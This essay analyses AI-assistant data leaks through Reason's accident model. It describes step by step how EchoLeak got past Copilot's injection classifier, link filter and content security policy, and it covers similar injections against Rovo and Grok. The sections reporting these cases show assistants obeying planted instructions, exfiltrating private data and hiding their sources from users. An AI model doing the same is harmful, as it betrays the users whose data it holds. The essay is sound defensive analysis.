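# Latent conditions and active failures when attackers exploit AI assistants

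## How an AI assistant can be made to leak data

In accident research, the psychologist James Reason distinguished latent conditions, the weaknesses that earlier decisions leave dormant in a system, from active failures, the errors and rule violations that set an accident off. The same distinction can be applied to attacks that make AI assistants leak data. In one kind of attack, an attacker writes a text, an assistant reads it while working for somebody else, and the assistant sends that person's private data to the attacker. The person may have done nothing except ask an ordinary question. EchoLeak, a well-documented flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed this kind of attack. The security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and made it public that June.

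### What the assistant does with a question

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Its core is a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. A model alone can draw only on its training data, which do not include last week's email, so products of this type add a search step. According to Microsoft's description of the architecture, when a user types a request, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open, adds relevant passages to the request, and sends it all to the model. The model's answer then goes back to the user. Microsoft also lists meetings, web pages and attached files as sources. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and Microsoft calls the step of adding material "grounding".

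Copilot reads only what the signed-in user has permission to read. This rule keeps one employee out of another's files, but it doesn't protect against text in emails from outsiders. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send such an email, and because the employee has permission to read it, Copilot can read it too.

### Why the model does not keep instructions apart from data

Prompt injection is text that an AI system treats as an instruction although its user or operator did not intend it as one. The injection is indirect when it arrives in content that the system reads, such as an email or a web page. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a page. The service joins the page's text to the user's request and passes both to the model as a single input, so an attacker who controls the page controls part of that input. The attacker can hide the injected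 text from human readers, for instance by setting it in white on a white background, but an injection does not need special formatting and can appear in a plain text file.

Prompt injection, like SQL injection, exploits the confusion of data with commands. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or a search term, and a carelessly written website executes it. The software developer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after the older attack. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is less useful for fixing the problem. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can send them separately and ensure that input never runs as a command. A language model has no such division.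 It calculates the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone without them can persuade to act on their behalf.

Developers label the parts of an assistant's input to show whether text came from the user or from a tool or web page, and training is supposed to make the model give the user's text priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. When they then gave the model text whose style and label disagreed, the classifier identified text that sounded like a user's request as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make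 an agent send out a file, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. The internal measurements came from four models of moderate size, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

Researchers can also measure the weakness by testing how a model behaves. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into one part or the other, and a model scores well if it follows the extra instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. The result is a score on a scale because models separate instructions from data only to some degree, whereas a database engine is expected to separate them every time.

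How often attackers can exploit this weakness depends on the model and on their persistence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the conversation they were attacking beforehand, which real attackers seldom can, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Newer models do better. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 scenarios of a test for browser agents, though in a broader test attackers with 15 tries still succeeded 2 percent of the time. Models have become much harder to fool, but an attacker who sends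 enough emails may still succeed.

### What else a leak requires

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A planted instruction alone is not enough. Each condition is a normal thing to want in an assistant. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, and observes that vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which data left. These fixes left the model as susceptible to planted instructions as before.

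Of the things a leak requires, people most easily overlook a route for the data to leave. Security researchers call the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it exfiltration. It doesn't require an attachment or an upload. Copilot could not send email on its own, but it could display formatted answers, which was enough because a web address can hold data. If the model writes an answer containing a link to the attacker's server, with a confidential figure in the address, a user who clicks the link sends the figure to the attacker. If the answer instead contains an image with the same sort of address, the browser requests the image as soon as it displays the answer, which sends the figure without any action by the user.

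An attack that uses the link needs one click from the user, and an attack that uses the image needs none. Both kinds have appeared in Copilot since EchoLeak. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a one-click flaw in June 2026, and *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a zero-click flaw in December.

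EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to open the attacker's email or click anything, but the victim did have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot finds the message by scanning the user's mail in the background. In the more technical accounts, the email stays in the mailbox until the user asks a question and the search step retrieves it. The attack therefore depends on a human action, though an entirely innocent one.

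### EchoLeak, step by step

Aim Security's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot before they had an attack. The head of the group, Ravia (2025), gives the fullest description in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. In this account, the attacker has no login or inside help and can only send the victim an email.

That email first had to pass a classifier, which Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them from the model. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia partly blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. The researchers also made the email long, with headings on many everyday office subjects, so that some passage would match whatever the user asked and Copilot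 would retrieve it.

Once a passage was in the model's input, its instructions were to find sensitive material in the rest of that input and write it into a web address. Ravia considers this central to the attack and proposes calling it "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted outsider directs the model to trusted data. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a comment with the same title as Ravia's article, sees no new pattern and no need for the term. In his view, EchoLeak is ordinary prompt injection, with the usual explanation that the model cannot take account of where its text came from.

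The second obstacle was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. It recognised only the common way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation the model uses to format its answers. The researchers used a less common form, which gave them a working one-click attack.

They then replaced the link with an image, where the filter had the same gap. The browser loaded the image automatically, so the user no longer had to click. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), presents each of the four steps as the defeat of a safeguard. That description does not quite fit this step, because the browser sent the data by loading an image, as it is designed to do, and no defence failed when it did so.

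The last obstacle was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own domains were. The researchers searched these domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They first found one in SharePoint, which would have required the victim to accept an invitation, and then one in Teams that worked without any action by the victim. The browser requested an image from an approved Microsoft address, and Microsoft's server passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

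Ravia's list of bypassed defences also has four entries, but it leaves out image loading and includes Copilot's naming of its sources. The email included an instruction not to mention it, which Copilot followed, so a victim who looked at the answer would have had little reason to suspect an outside message. Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so their study organises and comments on Ravia's account but does not independently confirm it. Microsoft's acknowledgement and repair of the flaw are stronger corroboration.

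Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted to fix the flaw in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to the same month. Microsoft made it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Microsoft and Aim Security published the flaw under the number CVE-2025-32711, its entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a database copy of the entry, also shows a rating of 7.5 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both judged that the attack was easy, worked over a network and needed neither privileges nor any action by the user. Unlike NIST, Microsoft also judged that the damage extended beyond the component containing the flaw and that an attacker could alter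 data to a small degree as well as read them.

EchoLeak is best understood as an attack that researchers staged but that could have happened to a customer, so it is closer to a near miss than to an accident. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites the company's disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Ravia knew of no affected customer either, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation. Microsoft has an interest in that answer, but it also runs the servers through which stolen data would have passed, and no victim has come forward. Some secondary pages still give the impression that criminals used EchoLeak. Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot*, for example, presents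 it alongside a hacking campaign as though both were attacks in progress.

Two accounts from Aim Security differ on whether customers could have prevented the leak. Ravia writes that, to the finders' knowledge, no administrator's setting would have stopped it. *EchoLeak*, the company's question-and-answer page, attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and says that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email. These statements could both be true if Microsoft added the setting when it fixed the flaw. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced options of this sort, but none of the three accounts gives the date. If the setting existed earlier, the customer's decision not to use it was also one of the things that went wrong.

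People who know the case well pick different items from that list. Microsoft registered EchoLeak as a form of injection, which draws attention to the attacker's input. Gruss says the "basic design flaw" is the mixing of trusted and untrusted data, which Copilot's engineers could not have fixed quickly. Willison blames a combination of features that are each harmless alone. A programmer might point to the link filter, which missed a documented piece of notation. The email also matters, because without it the other conditions could have lasted for years without harming anyone. Which of these are causes, and what kind of cause is each?

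## What Reason meant by active failures and latent conditions

Reason would have counted every item on such a list as a cause. In his view, an accident in a well-defended system needs several things to go wrong together, and none of them is enough alone. His research at the University of Manchester began with everyday slips, such as the time he was making tea while his cat howled for food and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of his accident model, describes how the disasters of the 1980s, among them Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, turned his attention from individual errors to the organisations in which people make them.

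### The definitions of 1990

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures from latent failures, his earlier name for latent conditions, by their timing. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate adverse effect, whereas a latent failure is present well before anyone could recognise that an accident has begun. He associated active failures with front-line operators such as pilots, train drivers and control room staff. Latent failures come mostly from designers, senior decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff, who work at a distance from the operation. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason's wider scheme defines an error as a planned action that fails to achieve what the person intended, and a violation as a deliberate departure from a rule, whether from habit, from need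 or, at the extreme, as sabotage.

A latent failure does harm only when it combines with what Reason called local triggering factors. Active failures are only one kind of trigger. Reason's other examples were technical faults and atypical system conditions, and he left the list open. He counted the unusual cold on the night before Challenger's launch as a trigger, even though no person caused it.

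In his 1990 paper, Reason associated active failures with operators only generally. Ten years later, in *Human error*, a medical journal article that shares its title with his 1990 book, he defined them by people's position, as the unsafe acts of those "in direct contact with the patient or system". The two definitions agree about a pilot who pulls the wrong lever but may disagree about an outsider whose act has an immediate effect. The article also mentions active failures and local triggers as if they were separate, so the 1990 paper is the better guide to how the terms fit together.

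### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that vehicles boarded through doors in the bow, flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, the British government's page on the accident, gives the number of deaths as 193. The formal investigation, which reported in September 1987, had confirmed 188 deaths.

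The ship had left harbour with its bow doors open. Reason called this an oversight and traced it to "a bizarre combination of active failures". He thought that overwork, too small a crew, and strong pressure from managers to keep to the docking schedule at Dover also contributed to it. He also named a local trigger that was no one's error on the day, which was that the ship was floating nose-down because of an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities. As Reason read the official inquiry, the people on board had inherited defects of design, organisation and management, and their own part was to create the conditions that revealed those defects.

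The nose-down trim is an awkward example of a trigger because it involved both a high tide, which passes in a few hours, and an unsuitable dock, which is a lasting weakness. By Reason's test of timing, the dock looks more like a latent failure. He may have grouped it with the tide because it only mattered when the tide was high. Classifying causes takes some judgement, even in a case Reason chose himself.

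### From the boardroom to the bow doors

Reason worked with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, to explain how a decision about staffing or timetables can lead to an open door. According to a first-hand account that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason put in the holes.

The planes stand for five things that any productive organisation needs. Decision makers (the system's designers and senior executives) set the goals and allocate money, equipment, people and time. Line management carries out their strategy through departments such as operations, training and maintenance. Preconditions are reliable equipment of the right kind and a skilled, alert and motivated workforce. Productive activities are what the people and machines do, coordinated in time and space. Defences are the safeguards an organisation adds where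 this work exposes people or things to hazards.

A problem can start on any plane and change form as it passes to the next. For example, executives cut a budget, the operations department runs short of staff, the staff work under time pressure, somebody omits a check, and the omission does harm if no defence catches it. Reason stressed that these connections are many-to-many. Poor training can lead to high workload, time pressure or ignorance of the system, and time pressure can also come from bad scheduling or maintenance failures. An investigator therefore cannot infer from an operator's error alone which decision lay behind it.

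Reason thought that some bad decisions were inevitable even in the best-run organisations. Executives have to divide limited resources between production and safety, and in the short term they tend to favour production. Money spent on production has a fairly predictable result, and the feedback is quick and clear. Feedback about safety is mostly negative and intermittent, and executives may not act on it until after a serious accident.

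### The nuclear data

Reason's numerical evidence came from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which ran an event-reporting network for utilities, analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes, a little over two per event. It attributed 52 percent of the causes to human performance, 33 percent to design, 7 percent to manufacturing and 3 percent to external causes, and classed 5 percent as other or unknown. Reason concluded that at least 92 percent of the causes, the total for human performance, design and manufacturing, were man-made.

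He also concluded that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of the root causes. He doesn't show the calculation, but he seems to have counted only failures to follow procedures. These made up 16 percent of the human performance problems, and 16 percent of 52 percent is 8.3 percent. Deficient procedures or documentation made up another 43 percent of those problems, and lack of knowledge or training 18 percent.

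The 8 percent is a narrow count. Miscommunication made up another 6 percent of the human performance problems, and some of the causes listed under miscommunication or lack of knowledge may also have begun with an operator. Including everything in both categories would raise the operators' share to about 21 percent of all causes, still a minority. The 8 percent is also a share of causes, about 32 in total. If each belonged to a different event, operators would have helped to start nearly 18 percent of the 180 events.

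The idea of a root cause poses a further difficulty, since analysts who look for one tend to overlook the last act and focus on what led to it. The data are good evidence that trouble in nuclear plants seldom originated with the operators, but they provide little information about how often an operator's act set it off.

### Pathogens, types and tokens

Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", which stay in the body until stress or a toxin helps them cause disease. He drew five assumptions from the comparison. The more pathogens a system contains, the more likely it is that some will meet the triggers that complete an accident. Complex and opaque systems contain more pathogens, although a simpler system may need fewer for an accident because it has fewer defences. People high in an organisation have the most opportunity to create them. Someone with access to the system and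 knowledge of it can assess its pathogens in advance but can't foresee every local trigger, though Reason added that some "could and should be anticipated". Safety specialists should therefore put more effort into finding and neutralising pathogens than into preventing active failures.

He reached the same advice by distinguishing failure types from failure tokens, a distinction that Patrick Hudson of Leiden University had been the first to apply to accidents. A type is a general weakness, such as deficient training, and a token is one specific form of that weakness, such as a crew's ignorance of some part of the system. The distinction repeats at each level, because that ignorance is itself a type that can produce many different unsafe acts. An organisation that corrects a type may prevent a whole class of tokens.

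Reason used the word "tokenism" for concentrating on preventing specific unsafe acts from recurring. He considered this futile because the number of possible unsafe acts is almost infinite and most of them are unforeseeable. In the 2000 article he compared active failures to mosquitoes. People can swat them one by one, but more will come, so it is better to build defences and drain the swamps where they breed.

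Reason allowed exceptions. Some unsafe acts, such as failing to wear safety equipment, are regular enough for a targeted programme to work. Others will happen whatever management does, and for those an organisation needs defences between the act and its consequences.

According to Reason, most organisations were badly placed to act on types. They collected reports of accidents and injuries, which arrive after the harm, and rarely had any channel for information about latent failures. He also borrowed a distinction between repair and reform from Ron Westrum, who studied how organisations respond to safety information. In a repair, the organisation admits the problem but changes only the dangerous item to stop the same failure from recurring, and denies any wider implication. In a reform, it accepts that the problem is general and acts on it everywhere.

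### Why "failure" became "condition"

Reason used the term "latent failures" in his 1990 paper and "latent errors" in *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of his book from the same year. By 1997 he was using "latent conditions". Larouzee and Le Coze report that Wreathall advised the change, because a decision can create a dormant weakness without being an error. In 2000 Reason wrote that such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be". A hospital may buy the best alarm on the market and find years later that the staff no longer trust it.

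The new term no longer implies blame, but it also makes the category much broader. Reason held that every strategic decision can introduce pathogens. An investigator no longer has to show that anyone made a mistake, so almost any earlier choice can qualify as a latent condition of the accident.

Latent conditions can provoke errors in the workplace, for example through understaffing or fatigue, and they can leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as unworkable procedures or construction faults. These gaps can lead to an accident without any active failure by front-line operators. Reason added a separate path for such accidents to a 1993 version of his diagram, after studying the reports on Challenger and other accidents, and in 2008 he wrote that unsafe acts at the sharp end "are not essential – though common". Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the losses of the shuttles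 Challenger and Columbia as examples. Both resulted from management decisions made before launch, and no unsafe act by either crew contributed.

### The Swiss cheese picture

The best-known version of the model appeared in the 2000 article. Rob Lee, who headed the air safety investigation bureau in Canberra, had suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Each slice is a layer of defence, which may be an alarm, a physical barrier, a procedure, or a person such as a surgeon or a pilot. A hole is a weakness in that layer, and either an active failure or a latent condition can make one. The holes keep opening, closing and moving. An arrow through the slices shows the path from a hazard to a loss, and it usually gets through only when the holes in many layers line up for a moment.

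In Reason's 1990 drawing, the slices were the five elements of production, with unsafe acts on a slice of their own. By 2000, every slice was a defence and unsafe acts were a kind of hole. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, thought the later drawing was perhaps too simple because Reason had removed the pathways that showed where the holes came from.

Perneger also tested whether people understood the picture. He showed it without labels to volunteers at a conference on health care quality and on related websites, and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model quite or very well. Of these, 72 percent recognised a slice as a barrier that protects patients, but only 48 percent took the arrow for the path from hazard to harm. When he asked where the picture showed an active error, 31 percent chose one of the holes, which is Reason's answer, 33 percent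 chose the alignment of the holes and 28 percent chose the arrow. Respondents could tick more than one answer, and Perneger marked them against his own reading of the model. The sample was small and self-selected, which should have favoured people who knew the picture well, but respondents still disagreed about where it showed the active failure.

### Objections and replies

Reason himself wrote in 1990 that the pathogen metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were "unacceptably vague". Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, among others, later objected that the Swiss cheese model doesn't tell practitioners how to decide what counts as a slice or a hole in a real case. In 2006 Reason reassessed the model with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Paries for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Larouzee and Le Coze quote his admission that standard scientific methods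 cannot refute it, and his reply that it was "never intended to be a scientific model on that level". They defend its vagueness because it lets engineers, managers and regulators share one picture. That is a good defence of a teaching aid, but it is less help to two analysts who disagree about whether a particular act was an active failure, since no finding could show either of them to be wrong.

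Other critics object to the arrow. Hollnagel called the model "complex linear", meaning that it adds up latent conditions and unsafe acts along a line, even though causes and effects in real organisations act on one another. Nancy Leveson, who developed a rival approach to explaining accidents, considers it a new version of H. W. Heinrich's 1931 domino model, in which the first domino to fall brings down the rest.

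Hopkins answers Leveson by distinguishing sufficient causes from necessary ones. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient for the fall of the last. In Reason's model, a failed defence does not make the next one fail, and the next will normally stop the accident. Each failure is necessary, because the accident would not have happened without it, but none is sufficient. If the defences were independent, the chance of all failing would be the product of their separate chances, so three defences that each fail once in a hundred times would let through one hazard in a million.

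Leveson also objects to that assumption of independence. Hopkins concedes that real barriers often depend on one another but says that this is "not the fault of the model". He is right that the Swiss cheese model is not a domino model, but his argument doesn't answer Hollnagel's complaint. In 1995 Reason published a diagram with double-headed arrows for feedback, but he soon abandoned it. He also described the holes as moving, which a printed picture cannot show. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, repeats the common criticism that the picture is static.

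Appealing to necessary causes also has a drawback, because every accident has infinitely many of them. Hopkins notes that an injured worker would have been safe if they had stayed at home that day. He recommends keeping only the causes that somebody can control. This is sensible for prevention, but the list of causes then depends partly on who can act.

The most serious objection is that latent conditions may be visible only in hindsight, and Reason was the first to explain why this mattered. The older theory that some people are prone to accidents had collapsed when researchers found that the people with the most accidents kept changing. He wrote that the pathogen metaphor would fail in a similar way if investigators could identify latent failures only after a particular accident. It needed general indicators of a system's health and a demonstrated connection between those indicators and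 accidents across many kinds of system. Tripod, a research project that Shell funded and Reason joined, used such indicators, called General Failure Types. By 2000 Reason was stating as a fact that people can identify and remedy latent conditions before an accident, though he cited no study for it in the article.

Sidney Dekker, another safety theorist, argues that accident investigations suffer from hindsight bias. Hopkins agrees when the purpose is to assign blame, but replies that hindsight is an advantage when the purpose is to learn how to prevent the next accident. This reply is reasonable, but it does not meet the test that Reason set in 1990. Reason observed that almost any accident analysis will find latent conditions, and that deeper analyses will find more. Finding them after an accident therefore proves little unless someone has looked equally hard at similar systems that had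 no accident.

In 1997 Reason wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes distant from the accident in time and place. A few years later, Mark Young and colleagues (quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze) warned that investigations using Reason's model could turn into a witch-hunt for "latent offenders", even when the main cause was human error in the traditional sense.

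## Latent conditions behind the leaks

An investigator can guard against such a witch-hunt by deciding what counts as a latent condition before looking for one. Four requirements follow from Reason's account, though he did not list them himself. The weakness must have existed before the attack, it must have been harmless alone, and some person or organisation must have been able to change it. It must also matter under other triggers, so that the danger would have remained if the attacker had never sent this particular email. The first two requirements come from Reason's definition, and the other two reflect his advice to correct general weaknesses instead of chasing single events.

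The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, uses a similar idea. Its *Investigation report terminology* defines a "safety issue" as a factor that could endanger future operations and that belongs to an organisation or system, not to one individual or moment. The ATSB separately judges whether a factor contributed to an accident, meaning that without it the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious. After a Boeing 747 overran a runway at Bangkok in 1999, the ATSB found that heavy rain had contributed but was not a safety issue. It classed the runway's lack of grooves as a safety issue, though investigators did not think this had contributed. Similarly, a weakness in an AI assistant may meet all four requirements and still have played no part in a particular leak. To call it a latent condition of that leak,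 an investigator also has to show that it contributed.

### EchoLeak, level by level

The latent condition closest to the model is the mixing of instructions and data, which did no harm as long as text from outside senders contained no hostile instructions. Even if nobody can stop the model from obeying such text, Microsoft could choose what text the model received. Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only when the user asks for it. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but in their table of safeguards they mark an internal-only default as unable to stop zero-click exfiltration. Their argument is more convincing than the table, which is theoretical, because an email that never reaches the model can't instruct it. However, the default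 would make Copilot less useful to people who work with customers and suppliers.

Copilot also had broad read access, and Ravia notes that anything in the model's input could leak, including the earlier conversation. The leak required some access to private data, but the breadth of that access mainly affected how much an attacker could take. That breadth still counts as a contributing factor under the ATSB's definition, which includes factors that made the consequences worse. Microsoft could have narrowed the access, and customers could have done so by limiting what each employee may open.

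Browsers load images automatically, which is harmless in most products. This allowed data to leak from Copilot only because a model with access to private data could write the image's address. Microsoft could have blocked external images in Copilot or loaded them only after the user clicked.

The approved domains included sites that an attacker could set up. The list that Ravia published has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a site. One of these covers sharepoint.com, where customers get their own subdomains. Another 14 entries are repeats. The repeats suggest that someone merged several lists without reviewing the result, though a program may have generated them. Microsoft has not explained them.

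The classifier was a defence, and removing it would have helped attackers, so the possible latent condition is Microsoft's reliance on it. Once an outsider's text had passed the classifier, no later safeguard limited which company data that text could direct the model to use. Ravia's remark that good training examples are scarce suggests that this gap would have mattered for many other emails too. How far Microsoft relied on the classifier is an inference, and Microsoft also had a link filter and a list of approved domains, so it evidently expected some injected text to get through.

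The link filter's failure to recognise one form of Markdown also meets the four requirements, but only in a narrow sense. An attacker could have used the gap with any injected instruction, but only in Copilot. A better filter would close it without other changes to the product.

Finally, Microsoft decided to release Copilot with all these weaknesses in place. That decision is better treated as the source of latent conditions than as one of them, because a decision is an event and cannot lie dormant. By mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted the product. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether its managers had a list of the weaknesses, postponed a stricter design, or thought the safeguards sufficient.

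### What outsiders can document

The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* describes how investigators test each possible factor for existence, influence and importance. There is good evidence that the technical conditions behind EchoLeak existed, because Aim Security's researchers observed them in the working product and Microsoft then repaired the flaw. There is also direct evidence that they influenced the outcome, since the zero-click attack failed until the researchers found a way round the list of approved domains.

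Outsiders have no comparable evidence about the management decisions. A formal accident inquiry can question managers and read internal documents, but the detailed public accounts of EchoLeak come from outside Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral say that some of their conclusions are inferences because the company's filters are proprietary.

In an analysis of EchoLeak, it is better to include the management decisions and mark them as inferred than to list only what outsiders can document. The ATSB's predecessor, the bureau that Rob Lee once headed, reported "significant factors" and usually included only those with a certain or nearly certain connection to the accident. The ATSB later acknowledged that most of the bureau's reports therefore listed technical problems and pilots' actions and rarely mentioned the organisation. The ATSB now accepts a factor that is more than 66 percent likely to have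 contributed. An EchoLeak analysis limited to what is certain would be similarly lopsided, with much about filters and nothing about the people who decided that the filters were enough.

### Rovo and Grok

Two other assistants leaked data in 2026, and comparing them with Copilot helps separate general weaknesses from those specific to one product. Atlassian sells software for tracking work and storing company documents, and its assistant, Rovo, works across these products. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some work tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide make Rovo add the contents of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's site, then open that address with its tool for retrieving web pages. Rovo needs no approval to do this, and a user who reopens the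 chat later sees only the suggested ticket updates.

The attack worked even when an organisation had switched off web search for Rovo, because the setting disabled searching but not the tool that opens the results. An administrator who had switched off search could reasonably believe that Rovo no longer contacted outside sites. This gap meets the four requirements, but its origin is unknown. Atlassian's engineers may have overlooked the tool or kept it so that users could ask about a link they had pasted in. PromptArmor, a security company, reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and received a case number and thanks. It followed up for more than two months without a further reply, then published its account while Rovo was still vulnerable.

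That August the security company Varonis disclosed a different attack on Rovo, called RovoBlast, which Atlassian has since fixed. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that when a signed-in user clicked a crafted link, it put the attacker's text into Rovo's chat box. Rovo could then collect internal material and send it out through a built-in agent that browses the web. Because the text arrived where the user's own instructions go, even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly might have obeyed it. RovoBlast is good evidence that Rovo's wide access and freedom to browse matter in more than one kind of attack. It also shows that not every such leak depends on the model mixing instructions with data.

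Atlassian's customers had only partial control over these conditions. They cannot remove Rovo completely, but Varonis advises them to disconnect unused services, prevent Rovo from accessing legal and financial material, and disable browsing agents they don't need. PromptArmor's finding suggests they should also check whether each switch does what they expect.

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes how Grok, xAI's consumer assistant, could leak a user's chat history to whoever had written a web page the user asked it to summarise. The researchers reported the flaw to xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. They blame filters that could not read the concealed instructions, and the lack of any record of where text came from or any control on what Grok sent out. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) also states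 that Grok was still leaking data, but it summarises an Ars Technica article about the same research, so it adds little independent support. Adversa AI withheld the working details, which is responsible but makes the result harder to check.

No public source explains why xAI had not fixed the flaw. The repair may have been difficult, or the company may have given it a low priority. xAI already knew about the flaw, but it was still latent in Reason's sense, which covers any dormant weakness, known or not.

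| | EchoLeak | Rovo, uploaded file | RovoBlast | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker's text arrives | Email that Copilot retrieves | File that the user uploads | Link that fills in the chat box | Web page that the user asks about |
| Private data within reach | Email, files and chats | Tickets, documents and connected services | Tickets, documents and connected services | Chat history |
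| Way out without approval | Browser loads an image | Tool opens a web address | Agent browses the web | Tool contacts an outside address |
| More specific gap | Link filter and approved domains | Search setting leaves the page-opening tool active | No warning that a link supplied the text | Filters cannot read concealed instructions |

In all four attacks, the assistant had access to private data, and data could leave without approval. In all but RovoBlast, the model also treated outside content as an instruction. The gaps in the last row seem more specific to individual attacks, though some also occur elsewhere. In January 2026, Varonis found that a link could fill in the chat box in Microsoft Copilot. PromptArmor reports that Rovo, like Copilot, displays images from its answers, and refers to attacks of that kind on five other products.

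How often a condition recurs depends partly on how broadly the investigator describes it. For example, "a way out" covers a browser, a page-opening tool and a browsing agent, which engineers would have to repair separately. All four attacks are also successes that researchers chose to publish. Many assistants probably have the same features and no known leak, so comparing these four attacks cannot show how much each condition raises the risk.

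### The problem of hindsight

Once people know that data leaked, almost any earlier design choice can look like a flaw. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe a 1991 study in which anaesthetists assessed identical care in cases with different outcomes. They consistently rated the care as substandard when the patient had done badly and as up to standard when the outcome was neutral. In other experiments, people who had learned how an event turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who had not, even after researchers had warned them about the effect. People also misremember what they knew beforehand. Investigators therefore cannot remove this bias by trying to ignore the leak, and need evidence from before it.

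Two of the conditions behind EchoLeak, the mixing of instructions with data and the use of links to send data out, were known weaknesses while Microsoft was selling Copilot to its early customers. When Aim Security published the flaw, Willison wrote that similar attacks, which sent out stolen data in the address of a link, had already appeared in "a dozen different products". His earliest case dates from April 2023. Reddy and Gujral cite a demonstration from the same year in which hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules.

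A manager in 2024 might have known about these weaknesses and still thought a zero-click theft unlikely. Reddy and Gujral write that before EchoLeak, people largely considered prompt injection theoretical, and there were no confirmed breaches. Ravia adds that earlier demonstrations needed the user to point a chatbot at malicious content, or could extract only limited data. The dates in the evidence support calling the weaknesses latent conditions, but they do not prove that leaving them in place was negligent.

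The risk of hindsight bias is greater when judging the Teams service that forwarded the data, because none of the published accounts cites an earlier warning about it. However, Reddy and Gujral classify this step as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to fetch an address. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, had already included this general weakness in its 2021 list for web applications. Microsoft could therefore have known about this type of failure without knowing about the specific instance, which Reason calls a token.

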